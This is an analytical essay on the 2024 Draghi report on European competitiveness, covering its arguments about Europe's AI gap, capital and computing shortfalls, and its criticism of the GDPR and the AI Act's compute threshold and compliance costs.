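# The 2024 Draghi report on the AI Act and Europe's competitiveness in AI

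## What the Draghi report is and which laws it discusses

*The future of European competitiveness* (2024), commonly called the Draghi report, is a study of the European Union's economy by Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and prime minister of Italy from 2021 to 2022. He wrote it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most of the report covers other subjects, such as energy prices, defence procurement and car manufacturing, and only a small share is about AI. But Draghi criticised two EU laws that directly affect AI: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which sets duties for AI according to risk.

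### The commission and the two parts

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament that she had asked Draghi for a report because Europe would do "whatever it takes" to keep its competitive edge. Draghi had used that phrase in 2012 when he promised to preserve the euro. Later in the address, she praised the AI Act, which was still a draft, as a "pro-innovation" law and a blueprint for the world, and urged lawmakers to adopt it as soon as possible. Parliament and the member states agreed on its substance that December and it became law the following summer, so Draghi's team was working on the report while the Act took its final form.

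Von der Leyen (2025) recalled in *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* that Draghi accepted on the condition that the report make a real difference, and that he had no interest in another academic paper. EU leaders expected the report in June 2024. The European Commission dates both parts to 9 September 2024, and Draghi presented them to the European Parliament on 17 September.

Part A, about 65 pages long, sets out the strategy. Its three main themes are closing the innovation gap with the US and China, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. Chapters on finance and governance follow. The report first mentions the AI Act in Part A, as an example in a paragraph on obstacles to the growth of technology companies. Part B, more than 300 pages long, contains the detailed analysis and recommendations. Ten of its chapters cover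 sectors such as energy, defence and pharmaceuticals, and five cover policies that apply across sectors. The subchapter on computing and AI is nine pages long. Draghi's proposals for simplifying EU rules are in the governance chapter at the end of Part B.

The report's recommendations are not binding. On its web page *The future of European competitiveness*, the European Commission describes the report as Draghi's "personal vision" and his findings as a contribution to its own work. To act on a recommendation that would change a law, the Commission has to propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) can alter or reject. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that Parliament and every member state had endorsed the report, which is nearly 400 pages long. The endorsement signals political support but commits governments to fairly little, because they can still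 vote against any particular amendment that follows from the report.

### The Letta report

Neither part has a chapter on the single market, the EU's common market for goods, services, capital and labour. Draghi explains in Part A that he gave it no chapter because Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, had already analysed it systematically.

Letta (2024) presented his report, *Much more than a Market*, to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, on 18 April 2024. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Much more than a Market*, the European Council had called for the report on 30 June 2023, some ten weeks before von der Leyen announced Draghi's. Research Professional News reported in *Former Italy prime minister Enrico Letta calls for joint digital infrastructure* that Letta would cover the single market and Draghi would cover competitiveness more broadly.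 Letta finished nearly five months before Draghi, whose report borrows from his.

Letta's best-known idea is a "fifth freedom" for research, innovation, data, knowledge, skills and education, which he wanted to add to the single market's existing four, the free movement of goods, services, capital and labour. *Research, innovation and data*, a paper from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, traces the idea to Jacques Delors, then the Commission's president, in 1989. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, agreed that Letta had found Europe's most urgent problem but thought that calling innovation a freedom was mostly a "rhetorical flourish". The criticism seems fair. The existing freedoms have force because the EU treaties grant them and companies and workers can go to court over them. Without a treaty change, a fifth would be a name for a set of policies. Some would be useful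 to AI developers, such as shared digital infrastructure and easier movement of researchers, but none would be a right in the same sense.

Letta's proposals on finance are more concrete. He wanted to revive the capital markets union, a long-stalled plan to merge the EU's national markets for shares and bonds, and rename it the "savings and investments union". Fast-growing young companies usually need to sell shares to investors because they have little to offer a bank as security. European households save a great deal, but differing national rules on insolvency, tax and supervision make it hard to gather those savings into large funds that invest across borders. Letta also backed a "28th regime", a set of EU-wide company rules that a firm could choose instead of national ones. The Centre for European Reform welcomed the emphasis on capital markets.

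Draghi relies on Letta's work more than his single acknowledgement suggests. One of his main premises is that innovative companies fail to grow in Europe largely because the single market is fragmented, and he refers readers to Letta for a systematic treatment of that market. His own single-market proposals are scattered through the sector chapters. Readers can also easily credit Draghi with ideas that Letta published first. At the Commission's conference on the first anniversary of the Draghi report, von der Leyen listed the fifth freedom and the 28th regime among her plans without mentioning Letta.

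Letta's report came out a month before the Council gave the AI Act its final approval, so it cannot contain evidence of how the Act works in practice.

### The productivity thesis

Draghi's economic argument begins with the gap in GDP per head between the EU and the US, adjusted for purchasing power. He puts it at 31% in 2002 and 34% at the time of writing. He attributes around 70% of the gap to lower productivity in the EU. The rest must come from fewer hours worked per head, because GDP per head equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per head.

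Draghi cares about productivity mainly because he expects the EU's workforce to be shrinking by close to two million people a year by 2040. If output per worker kept rising at its average pace since 2015, 0.7% a year, that would only be enough to keep total GDP constant until 2050. He also wants the EU to raise annual investment by about five percentage points of GDP to pay for digital technology, decarbonisation and defence. For comparison, the Marshall Plan came to between 1% and 2% of GDP a year in the countries that received it.

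EU labour productivity rose from 22% of the US level in 1945 to 95% in 1995 and has since fallen back below 80%. In the second step of his argument, Draghi attributes this decline to Europe largely missing the first internet revolution. It produced few large technology companies, and its other industries were slow to adopt the new tools. As evidence, he notes that when the main information and communication industries are excluded, annual productivity growth from 2000 to 2019 was 0.8% in the US and 0.6% in the EU. He adds that even this small difference may be an artefact, because the data cover only ten EU countries and productivity in the EU as a whole grew 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points faster than in those ten.

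The report's thesis is that productivity accounts for most of the income gap with the US, and technology for most of the productivity gap. I would be careful about linking the two claims, because the first is about the level of income in a single year and the second is about growth rates over two decades. The income gap was already 31% in 2002 and has widened by only three points since, even though European productivity has fallen far behind American productivity over that time. Rising employment in Europe probably kept the income gap from widening further. Draghi mentions in his foreword that many more women took jobs and that unemployment fell steadily after the crises of 2008 to 2012. Technology can therefore explain why Europe stopped catching up, but not all of the difference in living standards, since much of it already existed.

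Removing an industry from the statistics also shows only where the difference lies, not why Europe has so little of that industry. Regulation is one possible explanation, but so are scarce capital and divided markets. The GDPR applied for only the last 19 months of the period 2000 to 2019, and the AI Act for none of it. (A 1995 EU directive had already restricted the use of personal data.) Neither law can have caused much of the gap that Draghi measured, and he does not claim that they did. He worries that Europe will miss the next wave of technology, AI, as it missed the last one.

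### The GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

An organisation may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. Consent is the most familiar. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires the organisation to weigh its purpose against the interests of the people concerned. The organisation must also collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. It may not use health data and some other sensitive kinds unless a specific exception applies, and people can ask to see, correct or erase what it holds about them. These rules affect AI because developers train models on very large collections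 of text, images and records, many of which contain personal data collected for a different purpose.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company active in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead, and a European board of all the authorities settles disputes between them. The GDPR is a regulation, so the same text applies directly in every member state. Draghi complains that it is applied unevenly, which can happen because it leaves some choices to national law, such as extra conditions on health data, and because authorities can interpret the shared provisions differently.

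### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, the next category, are either used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, or are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. A third group of systems carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI software falls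 outside these groups and gets no substantial new obligations.

This scheme works for a product with one purpose but fits a large language model badly, since the same model may draft a poem or sort job applications. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies chiefly by the amount of computation used to train them, must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

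Article 113, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, though some provisions apply earlier and others later. The table follows the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the matching schedule from BIPT, Belgium's telecoms regulator. The EU has since moved some of the dates, and the Commission now gives August 2028 as the end of implementation.

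| Date | What begins under the original timetable | Distance from the Draghi report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties yet | Five weeks before |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Nearly 5 months after |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties | Nearly 11 months after |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk uses listed in the annex; transparency duties; most other rules | Nearly 23 months after |
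| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | Nearly 35 months after |

When Draghi published his report, no company yet had to comply with any part of the AI Act. He wrote in the present tense that the Act "imposes additional regulatory requirements" on general-purpose models above a certain size, but those requirements would not apply for almost eleven months, and the Commission could not fine the providers of such models for almost two years. The details of the requirements were also unsettled, so nobody could have reliably estimated the cost of compliance. Work on the code of practice that tells providers how to meet the rules for general-purpose models did not begin until three weeks after the report came out.

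Draghi's assessment of the AI Act is therefore a forecast, though it may be a good one. A law can change behaviour before it applies, if companies hire lawyers, redesign products or hold back a launch after seeing the final text, and such effects could have appeared by September 2024. But Draghi gives no figures for them in the passage of Part A where he brings up the Act. The GDPR, by contrast, had applied for more than six years when the report came out, long enough for economists to measure its effects on investment, data use and competition.

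## Why the report says Europe lags in AI: capital, computing power and company growth

Draghi treats regulation as one of several causes of Europe's lag in AI. He says Europe also lacks the money to build large AI companies, the computing power to train models, and a home market in which a company can grow quickly. He also points to a shortage of skilled people. The EU has 203 graduates in information and communication technology per million inhabitants, compared with 335 in the US, and many of Europe's best specialists leave for higher salaries. He does not think Europe is short of ideas. The EU accounted for 17% of the world's patent applications in 2021, close to the US share of 21%.

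The report uses these gaps to explain why 73% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) developed since 2017 came from the US and 15% from China. Most of its figures date from 2023 or earlier, and some have changed greatly since.

### Capital

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* reports that in 2023 AI companies received about $8 billion of it in the EU, $68 billion in the US and $15 billion in China. The gap was far wider for the most advanced generative models, for which a footnote gives an OECD estimate of €0.2 billion in the EU and $21.5 billion in the US, or roughly one to a hundred.

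Draghi also reports that US companies attract 61% of the funding for the world's top AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Part A omits the word "top" and presents the same percentages as shares of all AI start-up funding. Either way, 6% is low for an economy that produces around 17% of world GDP. *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (Martens, 2024), a paper for Bruegel, also puts the EU's share at 6% for the first half of 2024, out of more than $35 billion worldwide.

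Since then, spending on data centres has far exceeded these sums. US technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI driven irrelevance*. The EU's main investment plan totals €200 billion over several years, and much of it is repackaged from existing funds. Venture capital could not fill a gap of that size. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for data centres with their earnings from advertising and software, but few European companies earn as much.

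Draghi names two European developers of generative AI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and writes that they need large investments which the EU's capital markets do not provide. In September 2025, Mistral, based in Paris, raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with most of the money coming from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced a funding package of more than $500 million in late 2023, but by September 2024 it had shifted from competing on large general models to helping companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

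### Computing power

Most companies rent computing power over the internet from cloud providers. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 65% of the European cloud market. EU providers' combined share had fallen below 16% by 2021, and the largest, Deutsche Telekom, has 2%. Draghi expects the gap to widen. A large provider can spread its investment over more customers and sell them many connected services, while most EU providers offer basic computing and storage and resell the American companies' more profitable software. Land and energy also cost more in Europe.

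Rising training costs make the problem worse for AI developers. *The future of European competitiveness* estimates that these costs grew two- to threefold a year over the previous eight years, and warns that training one frontier model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. Martens assumes growth of about 2.5-fold a year and estimates a cost of $60 billion by 2030. Such forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. Doubling every year for six years multiplies the cost by 64, while tripling multiplies it by 729. But even the lower forecast of $10 billion is more than the $8 billion in venture capital that all AI companies in the EU raised in 2023.

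Draghi sees the public supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for high-performance computing, as one European strength in computing. Three of them, in Finland, Italy and Spain, ranked among the world's ten fastest when he wrote. Scientists had been their main users, but the Commission was beginning to open them to AI start-ups.

Martens doubts that these machines are much of an advantage. They were built for scientific simulation, which needs very precise arithmetic. Training a large AI model needs less precision but many more graphics processors, the chips that perform most of the calculations, and very fast connections between them. By his account, the EuroHPC machines have no more than a few thousand Nvidia processors, whereas Meta's most advanced centre reportedly has 600,000 AI chips. At $30,000 each, those would cost $18 billion, more than twice EuroHPC's budget of €7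 billion for 2021 to 2027. He then multiplies the $18 billion by nine, one Meta-sized centre for each EuroHPC machine, and concludes that the EU cannot afford $162 billion a year. That step adds little, since nobody has proposed nine such centres. The comparison with a single centre is enough to show that a high place in a ranking of scientific supercomputers is weak evidence of the capacity to train frontier models.

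Newer figures measure AI computing directly. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. Semafor reports the same share for Europe and 80% for the US, citing a group of policy thinkers who wrote the scenario Europe 2031. *Compute Forecast*, which provides the projections behind a similar scenario, projects that Europe will have only 3% to 5% by the end of the decade on its current course, with roughly 70% in the US and 15% in China.

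The EU's largest response is a programme for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing AI. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* describes a plan for over €10 billion of public money, which the EU hopes will attract another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened in July 2026, and that the chips would still be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so the full €30 billion would barely cover seven sites of the minimum size.

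### Companies that leave or stay small

Between 2008 and 2021, founders in Europe created 147 "unicorns", start-ups that went on to be worth more than $1 billion. Forty have moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the US. That is 27%, which Draghi's foreword rounds up to "close to 30%". The count covers all kinds of start-up and ends a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it describes an earlier generation of companies than today's AI developers.

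Draghi's most quoted statistic on company growth is that no EU company worth over €100 billion was set up from scratch in the last fifty years, while all six US companies worth over €1 trillion were. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of cut-off and definition. Microsoft (1975) and Apple (1976) fall just inside the fifty-year limit, while the German software company SAP (1972) falls just outside it. Draghi's definition of "from scratch" also excludes companies that grew out of established ones, such as ASML, which began in 1984 as a joint venture between two existing companies.

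He also argues that small companies are slow to use AI. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted it, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more revenue, and they have more data and more specialised managers. Very small companies make up a larger share of businesses in Europe than in the US, and the fragmented market that keeps them small therefore also slows the spread of AI.

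Draghi reports that 11% of EU companies had adopted AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the rate at 20% in 2025, with 55% among large companies and 17% among those with 10 to 49 employees. Adoption has risen faster than any other figure in this part of Draghi's argument. One likely reason is that the fixed costs he describes matter most to companies that build their own systems and hardly affect those that subscribe to an AI assistant.

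### Too few investors, or too few companies to invest in?

Draghi thinks Europe's low venture investment has more complicated causes than the usual explanation, a shortage of investors. He writes in Part A that "lower levels of VC finance in Europe reflect lower levels of demand". A start-up that succeeds in one member state has to deal with different national rules before it can sell in the next, so expansion is slower and more expensive than in the US, and the expected profit is smaller. A founder with smaller prospects needs less money, and the most ambitious founders go to America, where they find both customers and investors. European funds and stock markets then have fewer promising companies to finance, so they develop slowly too.

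Part B puts much more weight on the supply of capital. Draghi writes that Europe has few large pension funds, which in other countries are major investors in venture funds, and that EU financial regulation limits how much capital is available for innovation. He lists capital, skills and the fragmented market as three weaknesses, but does not attribute the lack of capital to the fragmented market.

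Some of the evidence supports the argument from demand. European households save more than American ones, so there is no general shortage of savings. Capital also crosses borders easily. If Europe had plenty of promising companies and only lacked investors, American funds could finance them where they are, and fewer would need to move. But the relocations are weaker evidence than they seem, because investors often want the companies they finance to be nearby. Counting headquarters doesn't show whether companies moved to San Francisco for customers or for funding.

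Weak demand for capital does not easily explain why Europe's pension funds are small. Many European countries pay today's pensions out of today's contributions and so never built up large funds. That choice was unrelated to how many start-ups wanted money, and removing every barrier in the single market would not reverse it. CFG's *AI preparedness*, from a Brussels think tank, accordingly lists a unified EU framework for capital markets first among its urgent measures. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from a research centre on regulation, recommends both risk-tolerant capital and a deeper single market.

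Martens offers a third explanation, which may fit AI best, that European developers lack access to customers. A developer of large models needs enough paying customers to recover a huge fixed cost. Microsoft can put a model into office software that companies already use, and Google can put one into its search engine. A European start-up has no such outlet, so it ends up working with an American company that does. Martens argues that public money might make up for a lack of investors but not for this lack of customers.

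The two companies Draghi names fit this explanation better than they fit a plain shortage of capital. Aleph Alpha had announced a large funding package but still concluded that its models would not pay for themselves. Mistral found a large European investor once it looked able to grow. Two cases cannot settle the question, but with the rest of the evidence they suggest that fragmentation explains a good deal about ordinary software companies and less about frontier AI. This is because a model developer can sell worldwide over the internet but must spend enormous sums before its first sale.

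Which reform should come first depends on whether Europe is short of good companies or of investors. If good companies are scarce, extra public capital will mostly bid up the price of the few that exist or follow them abroad. If investors are scarce, a unified market will help little until companies can get the money to expand across it. Draghi wants both reforms, with better financing arriving "as barriers to growth within the European markets are removed".

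### What Draghi proposes

To increase the supply of capital, Draghi recommends tax and other incentives for "business angels", individuals who invest in very young companies, and a review of the rules that make it costly for insurers to hold shares. He would also let the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, take more risk and invest alongside private funds in larger ventures. To increase demand for capital, he proposes an "Innovative European Company", a legal form much like Letta's 28th regime. It would also cover insolvency and a few aspects of labour law and tax.

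Most of Draghi's computing proposals would go into a new EU Cloud and AI Development Act. EuroHPC would get more capacity for training AI and link up with private data centres. Public computing centres could give small companies computing time as "computing capital" in exchange for share options, royalties or dividends, and reinvest the returns in new machines.

The idea is attractive because a young AI company often needs computing time more than cash. But most start-ups fail, and the successful ones usually take years to produce a return, while AI chips go out of date quickly. Martens puts their useful life at under a year, which is probably too pessimistic, but even chips that last five years might need replacing before the first large payout. Taxpayers would therefore have to fund the scheme for a long time. Martens also asks how the centres would divide scarce computing time between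 scientists and companies, and whether a start-up could keep using the machines to serve customers after training its model. Draghi wants EuroHPC to support running models as well as training them, but does not say how a fast-growing company would get enough capacity.

Draghi considers it "too late" to build challengers to the hyperscalers in cloud computing generally, because the investment would take money from areas where Europe has better prospects. Martens, however, says Draghi wants the EU to do more to create its own hyperscale infrastructure. Draghi would reserve the most sensitive services, such as encryption and government data, for providers under European control, and let those providers use American technology for the rest.

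Draghi is more ambitious about AI in industry. He proposes an "EU Vertical AI Priorities Plan" to fund specialised models in ten fields: cars, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, pharmaceuticals and healthcare. Companies in each field would pool their data, with protection from antitrust action. Research teams would compete for funding in stages, with the weaker teams dropping out.

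Martens objects that the market for specialised models is already very competitive and needs no subsidy. This is a good argument against paying start-ups to adapt existing models, which thousands already do, but a weaker one against pooling data. A carmaker's production records are valuable to its rivals, so competition among AI developers will not persuade it to share them. An antitrust exemption will not persuade it either, since it only makes sharing legal. The plan would need to offer companies more than they give up by sharing, and Draghi is vague about what they would get.

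Two years later, the Commission was still trying to speed up the use of AI in several of the same fields, including healthcare, manufacturing and agriculture (Vyggo, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*, 2026). The EU's envoy for industrial AI said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

### The Transformative AI Strategy of September 2026

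*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) proposes a different order of priorities. Its more than 40 recommendations come from a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers, though not every contributor endorses all of them. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group. Its senior members include the Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Martens was an adviser.

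The strategy's first priority is guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems. The group considers building such systems in Europe or securing access to foreign ones, and concentrates on the second option because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Draghi had reached a similar conclusion about cloud computing in 2024, but he still hoped that European developers could compete with American ones. The strategy also leaves out how to promote companies' use of AI, which is the purpose of Draghi's plan for ten industries.

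On computing, it is far more ambitious than he was, with a target of raising Europe's share of world AI computing from 5% to 15% by 2030. If world capacity grows fivefold in that time, Europe's must grow fifteenfold to meet the target. Schnitzer estimates that Europe needs 45 gigawatts of additional power for data centres by 2030, at a cost of around €1.3 trillion, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). At that rate, about €29 billion per gigawatt, the whole gigafactory programme would pay for roughly one of the 45 gigawatts.

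Schnitzer accepts that European companies cannot raise such a sum alone and wants the EU to attract more foreign investment. This fits poorly with her reason for building the data centres, which is to avoid depending on foreign powers. Even with American owners and chips, though, data centres in Europe would come under European law and would be harder for a foreign government to switch off. *Compute Forecast* similarly argues that a country would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts half of the world's computing power. With a 15% share, Europe would have much less of that protection.

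## What the report says against the GDPR and the AI Act, and whether the argument holds

Draghi criticises EU digital law in two main places. Part A has one dense paragraph on the regulatory barriers that young technology companies face, and Part B has a milder paragraph on the GDPR and the AI Act. The argument in Part A, with some support from the governance chapter of Part B, runs as follows:

1. The EU has a great many digital laws and regulators.
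2. Many of these laws prescribe conduct in advance instead of penalising harm afterwards.
3. Compliance costs small companies more, in proportion to their size, than large ones.
4. Limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it harder to assemble large training sets.
5. So only large companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and young ones may avoid Europe altogether.

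In Part B of *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable". He objects to their complexity, their overlaps and the uneven national enforcement of the GDPR. He describes the harm cautiously, saying the laws "can undermine" AI development and create a "risk" that European companies miss early innovations. He then writes that the EU faces "an unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. In the same sentence, he asks for the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards".

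Those two phrases are hard to reconcile. If the trade-off is unavoidable, lighter rules must reduce some protection, but removing a duplicate form reduces none and so involves no trade-off. Draghi names safeguards for fundamental rights and product safety as one side of the trade-off but never says which he would weaken.

Readers have therefore drawn different conclusions. Borghi (2024), an Italian legal scholar, takes Draghi to mean that Europe cannot have both strong fundamental rights and innovation, and calls the criticism of the GDPR unfounded. Lawfare notes that Draghi stops short of directly opposing digital regulation. Eight days after the report was published, Draghi told the European Parliament that removing regulatory hurdles was "not about deregulation" but about balancing caution with innovation and applying the rules consistently (*Address by Mr. Draghi*, 2024).

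### A hundred laws and 270 regulators

Part A counts around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators "active in digital networks across all Member States". The second figure is not a count of AI regulators, and it averages only ten per country. A company selling an AI product would deal with a few of these regulators at most.

The number of laws is a poor measure of burden too, because one EU law can replace 27 national ones. The governance chapter also relies on counts, comparing about 13,000 EU acts between 2019 and 2024 with some 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions at the federal level in the US. But only 515 of the EU acts went through the ordinary legislative procedure, while 5,713 were implementing acts, which mostly settle technical details. The US figure leaves out the thousands of comparable rules issued by federal agencies. Draghi himself warns that the different political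 and legal systems prevent a direct comparison.

Draghi's better evidence is about EU laws that fail to replace national ones. The GDPR lets member states set their own privacy rules in 15 areas, and he counts 16 data protection authorities in Germany alone. Part A adds that the GDPR allows researchers to use patient data, but countries have taken up this option unevenly, so drug companies cannot use much of Europe's electronic health data. An AI developer that wants hospital records from five countries may therefore need five legal analyses.

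Draghi calls much of this gold-plating, but the term doesn't fit his own example, the age at which children can consent to the use of their data online. It ranges from 13 in Belgium and Denmark to 16 in Germany and Ireland. The GDPR sets a default of 16 and lets countries go as low as 13, so the countries that depart from the default have loosened the rule. Companies still have to handle several different ages, but that is because EU lawmakers deliberately left the choice open. Governments want to keep such choices, and Draghi reports that the member states resisted further harmonisation of the GDPR in December 2023.

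### Rules set in advance

Part A says that many EU laws dictate "specific business practices" in advance to avert potential risks. This describes the AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems fairly well, since providers must complete their documentation and checks before they sell a system. It describes the GDPR less well, because that law often requires only "appropriate" security measures and leaves each company to work out what is appropriate, given its risks and the cost. Draghi's other complaint, about legal uncertainty, fits the GDPR better. The two complaints have opposite remedies, because a precise rule reduces uncertainty by taking away flexibility.

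Some companies value knowing the rules in advance. An executive told Fortune (2026) that considering regulation first keeps a company from restarting a project when an overlooked risk appears, and that the AI Act gives clients in high-risk industries more confidence in the company's products. This is one person's view, from a business whose customers already care a great deal about trust. A start-up still looking for its first product may prefer to take the risk and fix problems later.

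Penalising harm afterwards also requires someone to notice it. A job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects will rarely know why, and cannot easily sue. The case for rules in advance is therefore good for hiring or credit scoring, but weaker for products whose failures are visible and easy to repair. Draghi's paragraph does not distinguish between these uses, although the AI Act does.

### The compute threshold

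Part A's only example from the AI Act is the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then notify the Commission, test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. Draghi notes that some state-of-the-art models already exceed the threshold.

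Developers can estimate the computation for a typical language model with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

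Training a model that crosses the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is expensive. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Draghi wrote, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a real training run, so reaching the threshold takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, a single run costs $14 million to $21 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Most start-ups never spend that much. The extra duties therefore fall almost entirely on the largest developers, which makes the threshold an odd example of a burden that only large companies can bear.

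Draghi could correctly reply that Europe wants its small developers to become large ones, and that any European company that catches up will also pass the threshold. A developer whose biggest model used a tenth of the threshold amount of computation would pass it in a little over three years if it doubled its computation every year. But those companies would then have the same duties as their American rivals, which must also comply if they offer their models in the EU. To show a disadvantage, Draghi would need evidence that complying costs a great deal compared with the training run, and he gives no estimate.

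Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that, as chips improve, it will cover models that are no longer among the most capable. To address this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold and lets providers argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

### Costs for small companies

The governance chapter puts the cost of complying with the GDPR at up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized companies and up to €10 million for large ones. Large companies pay much less per employee. One of the chapter's notes gives an average of €1.3 million for a company with 500 staff, or €2,600 per employee. An organisation with 50,000 staff that spent the full €10 million would pay €200 per employee. These figures are rough, and the €10 million is the top of a range that large companies told the accounting firm PwC they planned to spend.

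In the surveys Draghi cites, 55% of small and medium-sized companies named regulation and administrative burden as their greatest challenge. Start-ups ranked it second, at 52%, behind access to finance. Young AI developers are more like start-ups than like the average small business, so the start-ups' ranking supports his chapters on capital at least as much as his complaint about regulation.

The GDPR exempts small companies from very little. The AI Act does more for them, with simplified technical documentation, lower maximum fines and free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes. It also exempts most research and development until a product is ready for the market, whereas the GDPR applies as soon as a developer collects personal data. The GDPR is therefore more likely than the AI Act to hold back a start-up in its first years.

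Draghi made his most dramatic remark on the subject at the press conference in Brussels on 9 September 2024, not in the report's passages on AI. ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the GDPR and the AI Act that "we are killing our companies", but other outlets have a narrower version. Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024) has "small businesses" in its headline, and nocash.ro has "small companies", just after an estimate that the GDPR had cut the profits of small technology companies by more than 15%. In that version, he was talking about the GDPR's effect on small firms, not the AI Act's effect on European industry.

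### The study behind the 20% figure

Draghi's main quantitative evidence on data comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). The economists used a large cloud provider's records of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it used every month from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU companies with similar American ones in the same industries, before and after the GDPR began to apply in 2018. This comparison removes any change that both groups shared, such as the general growth of cloud computing. Two years after the law took effect, EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the American companies.

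Demirer and colleagues inferred the cost figure from this behaviour. They estimated how easily companies can substitute computing for data, and found that companies can hardly do so. They then calculated what rise in the price of data would explain the shift they observed. The rise was 20% on average, with 24% for software companies and 18% for manufacturing and services. Larger companies had smaller increases, which is the best evidence for Draghi's claim that regulation burdens small companies most.

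*The future of European competitiveness* describes the 24% and 18% in a note as a "cost increase due to GDPR compliance", without saying that they refer to the cost of data. A reader could easily conclude that the GDPR made software 24% more expensive to produce. In the version Draghi cites, total production costs for software companies rose by only about 0.5%, because data storage is cheap compared with computing, and both are small next to salaries and other expenses.

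In a revision of February 2026, Demirer and colleagues reported somewhat higher data costs and similar effects on total costs:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The average rise in the cost of data is now 22.4%. Across all EU companies in these industries, the extra production costs come to €18.1 billion a year. The total is large, but the amount per company is too small to decide whether a software business succeeds.

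The study may understate or overstate the GDPR's net harm, because it leaves out multinationals, any effect on innovation, and the benefits of privacy. It also ends in 2021, before the boom in generative AI, and measures ordinary business storage, not the collection of training data. The worst outcome for a developer of language models is discovering after an expensive training run that it had no right to use the data, and a small rise in average costs does not capture that risk.

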